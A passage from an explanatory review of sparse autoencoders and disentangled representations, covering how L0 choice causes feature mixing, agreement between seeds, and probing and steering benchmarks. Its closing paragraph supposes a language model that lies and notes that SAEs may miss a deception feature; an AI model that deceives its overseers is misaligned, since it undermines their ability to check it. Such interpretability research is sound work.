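| Gender | 0.40, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.57 | 0.36, 0.04 | 0.44, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.31, 0.18 | 0.35, 0.22 | 0.46, 0.19 | 0.49, 0.23 |
| Hair colour | 0.37, 0.28 | 0.44, 0.17 | 0.38, 0.26 | 0.37, 0.28 |

On gender, ZeroDIM best balances changing the attribute with preserving the rest of the picture. TediGAN and LORD hardly change the attribute, and StyleCLIP changes much else with it. On glasses, ZeroDIM has the largest side effects of the four, and on hair colour it ties with TediGAN. Gabbay and colleagues warn that such measurements can mislead. They rely more on the edited pictures and judge ZeroDIM's to be clearly better.

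CLIP is now several generations old, and current multimodal models should label photographs more accurately and cover more attributes. Labelling would still require a list of attributes, and the labels would carry over any biases the labelling model learned from its training data, a risk that Gabbay and colleagues raise about CLIP.

### Where supervision ends and bias begins

Researchers disagree about whether learning from pairs or time order counts as unsupervised. Klindt and colleagues count learning from unlabelled video as unsupervised, following older work on slowly changing features. Locatello and colleagues call unannotated pairs weak supervision, although two neighbouring video frames are such a pair. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* calls methods "not fully unsupervised" if they need someone to cut a recording into segments, and it replaces the segment numbers with a hidden state that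 the model infers.

The order of a video's frames is information in the data, since shuffling them leaves every image unchanged but destroys what PCL and SlowVAE learn from. SlowVAE's preference for sparse changes is an inductive bias, and it helps only if the world changes sparsely. If the second programmer made a film by changing one scrambled number at a time, SlowVAE should recover the scrambled numbers.

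Whoever collects the pairs chooses which factors they separate. For example, photographing each object under several lamps makes lighting a factor separate from the object, without any labels. Deliberate intervention gives the most control, because the experimenter decides which quantity to change. It still doesn't guarantee good results in practice, as the method that uses interventions did far worse on real images of the light tunnel than on simulated ones.

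In ordinary video, the way things move determines which factors change, and these need not match the factors people have in mind. A pedestrian who walks towards a camera grows larger in the frame and usually moves lower in it. Two factors change if the code represents size and vertical position, but only one changes if it represents distance. A preference for sparse changes therefore favours distance, and a benchmark that scores models on size and vertical position would count that code as entangled.

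## Sparsity strength and labels in language-model features

Nobody has a complete list of the factors inside a language model, whereas someone judging a code for pedestrians can at least name the candidates. At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model that Google released in 2024, the list has 2,304 numbers. Each number tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one doesn't help much.

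The usual explanation is that the model represents many more concepts than its activation vectors have entries, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of those vectors. The vector for "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America" and "starts with C". Researchers call such a concept a feature. Features are like the factors of variation in images, except that most features are absent from any given token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find these directions without labels.

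### How a sparse autoencoder works

  1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector x for each token.

  2. The SAE's encoder multiplies x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number for each latent. There are far more latents than numbers in x. With 32 times as many, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728.

  3. An activation function sets most of the latents to zero. TopK keeps the k largest for each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so that the average is k per token. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and removes any value below it.

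  4. The decoder multiplies each remaining latent aⱼ by that latent's direction dⱼ and adds the results to a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ

  5. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus, in some versions, a sparsity penalty with weight λ:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The average number of active latents per token is called L0. Like β in a VAE, it limits how much information the code can hold. TopK and BatchTopK set L0 directly, while in the other versions it depends on λ.

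The inductive bias is that features are sparse and add up linearly. Suppose a token contains one feature with strength 1. A latent that points along the feature can reconstruct it alone. If two orthogonal latents each lie 45 degrees from the feature, both have to be active, at 0.71 each. A limit on active latents therefore favours some axes over others, much as independent noise does in a VAE, but only if the features are sparse. Sparsity also can't separate two features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can do so reliably without further assumptions.

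### When too few latents can be active

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice. They plot it against reconstruction error and prefer the SAE design with the lower error at each L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE trained at a different L0 learns the wrong features.

They tested this on synthetic activations built from known features. The smaller set had five features with perpendicular directions, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount, and when there was no correlation,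 they picked up none.

A two-feature example from their proof shows why. The features are "animal" and "dog", which have perpendicular directions and strength 1 when active. Only "animal" is active on 40% of tokens, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. On average, 1.2 features are active per token, but the SAE can use only one latent per token. The table gives the squared error for three sets of decoder directions, written as (animal, dog).

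| First latent | Second latent | Error, animal alone | Error, both | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| (0.83, 0.55) | (0, 1) | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct directions, in the first row, have the highest loss because the SAE has to leave out "dog" or "animal" whenever both are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare them with the second row, where the animal latent leans towards "dog". The third row does better than both, with no error. Someone would probably label its second latent "dog", but raising it would also raise "animal", and the animal latent would be inactive on every dog.

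Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a version for any number of features. If some tokens have more active features than the SAE may use, the correct directions are not even a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from them. They prove this for an SAE without the constant vector b, where it implies mixing even between independent features. The trained SAEs didn't mix independent features, probably because b can supply the average amount of what is missing. When features are correlated, the missing amount depends on which latents are active, and a constant vector can't correct for that.

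A larger test used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. When an SAE was trained with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. Researchers who compared the two on a plot of L0 against reconstruction error would therefore reject the correct SAE.

At an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned mixtures, though many latents were still correct. The two-feature example suggests that it learned mixtures because the limit no longer rules out the rotated code. If both latents may be active, the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) reconstruct every token perfectly, as the true ones do.

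An L0 that is too low does more lasting damage than one that is too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE found the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. The AnnealedVAE's information budget also rises during training, as L0 did in the second case.

### Finding the right L0 without labels

The true L0 of real activations is not known, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a substitute that needs no labels. They average the absolute cosine similarity over every pair of decoder directions. Mixing features raises this average. For example, two latents that each contain a 0.3 share of the same third feature have directions with a cosine of 0.09, while unmixed, perpendicular features have a cosine of zero. In the synthetic tests, the average was lowest at the true L0.

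They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. As a check, they used sparse probing, which trains a classifier to predict a labelled property of the text from a small number of latents. Across more than 100 such tasks, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. The average similarity rose steeply as L0 fell below about the same value.

The measure is more useful for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was almost flat over a wide range, and its lowest point was not at the L0 where probing worked best. There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend combining the measure with labelled tests where these exist. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, which they consider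 too low.

An SAE can still mix features when its L0 is correct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, a much harder problem than 50 features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE the correct L0, 20, and the correct number of latents. The features were independent, so correlations could not have caused the mixing.

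When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), though they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its limit applies to every token, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common.

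### How far two runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and the two saw the same data in the same order, differing only in their random seed. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

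By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

VAEs also vary a great deal between seeds, but there the question is which run found the factors, whereas each SAE run may have found a different subset of a much larger set of features. SAEs with more latents agreed less between seeds, and longer training raised agreement. Older SAEs, which penalise the size of the latents instead of using TopK, agreed more. Agreement also fell as the number of active latents (L0) rose. Choosing L0 by agreement between seeds, as UDR does for VAE settings, would therefore favour low values, which performed badly in the probing tests.

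Many of the unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE had a much vaguer description. An interpretable latent found in one training run may therefore be missing from another.

Interpretability is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping the decoder directions close to their random starting values (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). Across their tests, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing single facts.

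These restricted SAEs were only partly random, since a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length to be learned. Freezing the decoder completely reduced explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58. But at an L0 of 225, SAEs with frozen decoders did as well on sparse probing as fully trained ones. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a given label by chance.

### Detecting a concept, with and without labels

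A probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that predicts from an activation vector whether a concept is present. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAE latents to help probes most when labels were scarce or unreliable, because a basis of meaningful concepts should be a good inductive bias. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and ran their main tests on Gemma-2-9B.

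For an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average value differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression on them. The SAE probes therefore used labels too. The alternatives were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activation vector. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data, first with SAE probes among the options and then without.

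With plenty of labels, this procedure chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then cut the training set to as few as two examples, and separately made one class rare. Neither change gave SAE probes an advantage on average. With up to half of the training labels flipped at random, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression. SAE probes did worse when the test data differed from the training data. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not respond to it in French.

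SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of the datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token in a text and the alternatives only the last one, then fell to 8.7% when the alternatives could also use every token. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset seemed to be wrong, judging by a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE latent for ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the wrong labels.

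*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. It used 500 concepts taken from descriptions of an SAE's own latents, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines a language model's ratings of how well the answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The table averages over two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models.

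| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, the simplest way to use labels, takes the average activation with the concept minus the average without it as the concept's direction. It beat the SAE at both tasks. But using labels to choose the SAE latent closed most of the gap in detection, so the SAE often had a suitable latent but the automatic descriptions pointed to the wrong one. Even with the latent chosen this way, the SAE did only about as well as a classifier that counts words, which scored 0.914.

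More recently, *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compared SAE latents with the raw coordinates of the SAE's input, again using the same labels to select from both. The best raw coordinate beat the best SAE latent in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.18 on the same detection scale. The SAEs had only 1,024 latents each, so larger ones might do better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) takes the accumulated results to suggest that the usual scores overstate how useful SAEs are.

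### Steering with selected latents

In AxBench, labels did not guarantee good steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but scored below the SAE at steering. Using labels to choose the SAE's latent improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. Their labels were the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured how well each latent predicted each tag, dropped rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. On several of the sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

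This shows that some SAE latents steer well and that labels can be used to find them. It is weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the pairs that suited the SAE best, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's own list of 500 concepts. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags, which are simpler than AxBench's concepts, so LoRA might also have scored higher with them.

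They also found that SAEs with an L0 of about 10 steered roughly as well as those with a higher L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had suspected that a low L0 might explain poor steering, because a mixed latent pushes the model towards several features at once. The finding and the suspicion may be compatible, since selecting latents that closely match a tag probably leaves out the worst mixtures.

### Concepts nobody thought to label

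After the probing and steering results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would deprioritise SAE research. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, respond that the negative results all concern concepts named in advance. A reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the original activation, so they find it unsurprising that a probe on the activation does better, but a probe can't be used to find concepts that nobody has listed.

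Their main example is a study of which news headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions became hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. A second example looks at what a language model represents while writing a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, and the model later ended the second line with "rabbit". Experiments that altered the activations confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

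The defence is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against SAEs in detection and steering. It rests mostly on a few successful applications, and Movva also led the headline study. That study still relies on labels, since it uses engagement figures to select the latents, and properly testing a hypothesis requires labelling headlines for the new concept.

Checking hypotheses against fresh labels makes discovery more tolerant of a faulty SAE, because a hypothesis based on a mixed or badly described latent will usually fail the check. But a missing latent produces no hypothesis to check. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. Failing to find a feature for deception would be weak evidence that the model has none, because Paulo and Belrose measured limited agreement between seeds, and Korznikov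 and colleagues' SAEs missed rare features.
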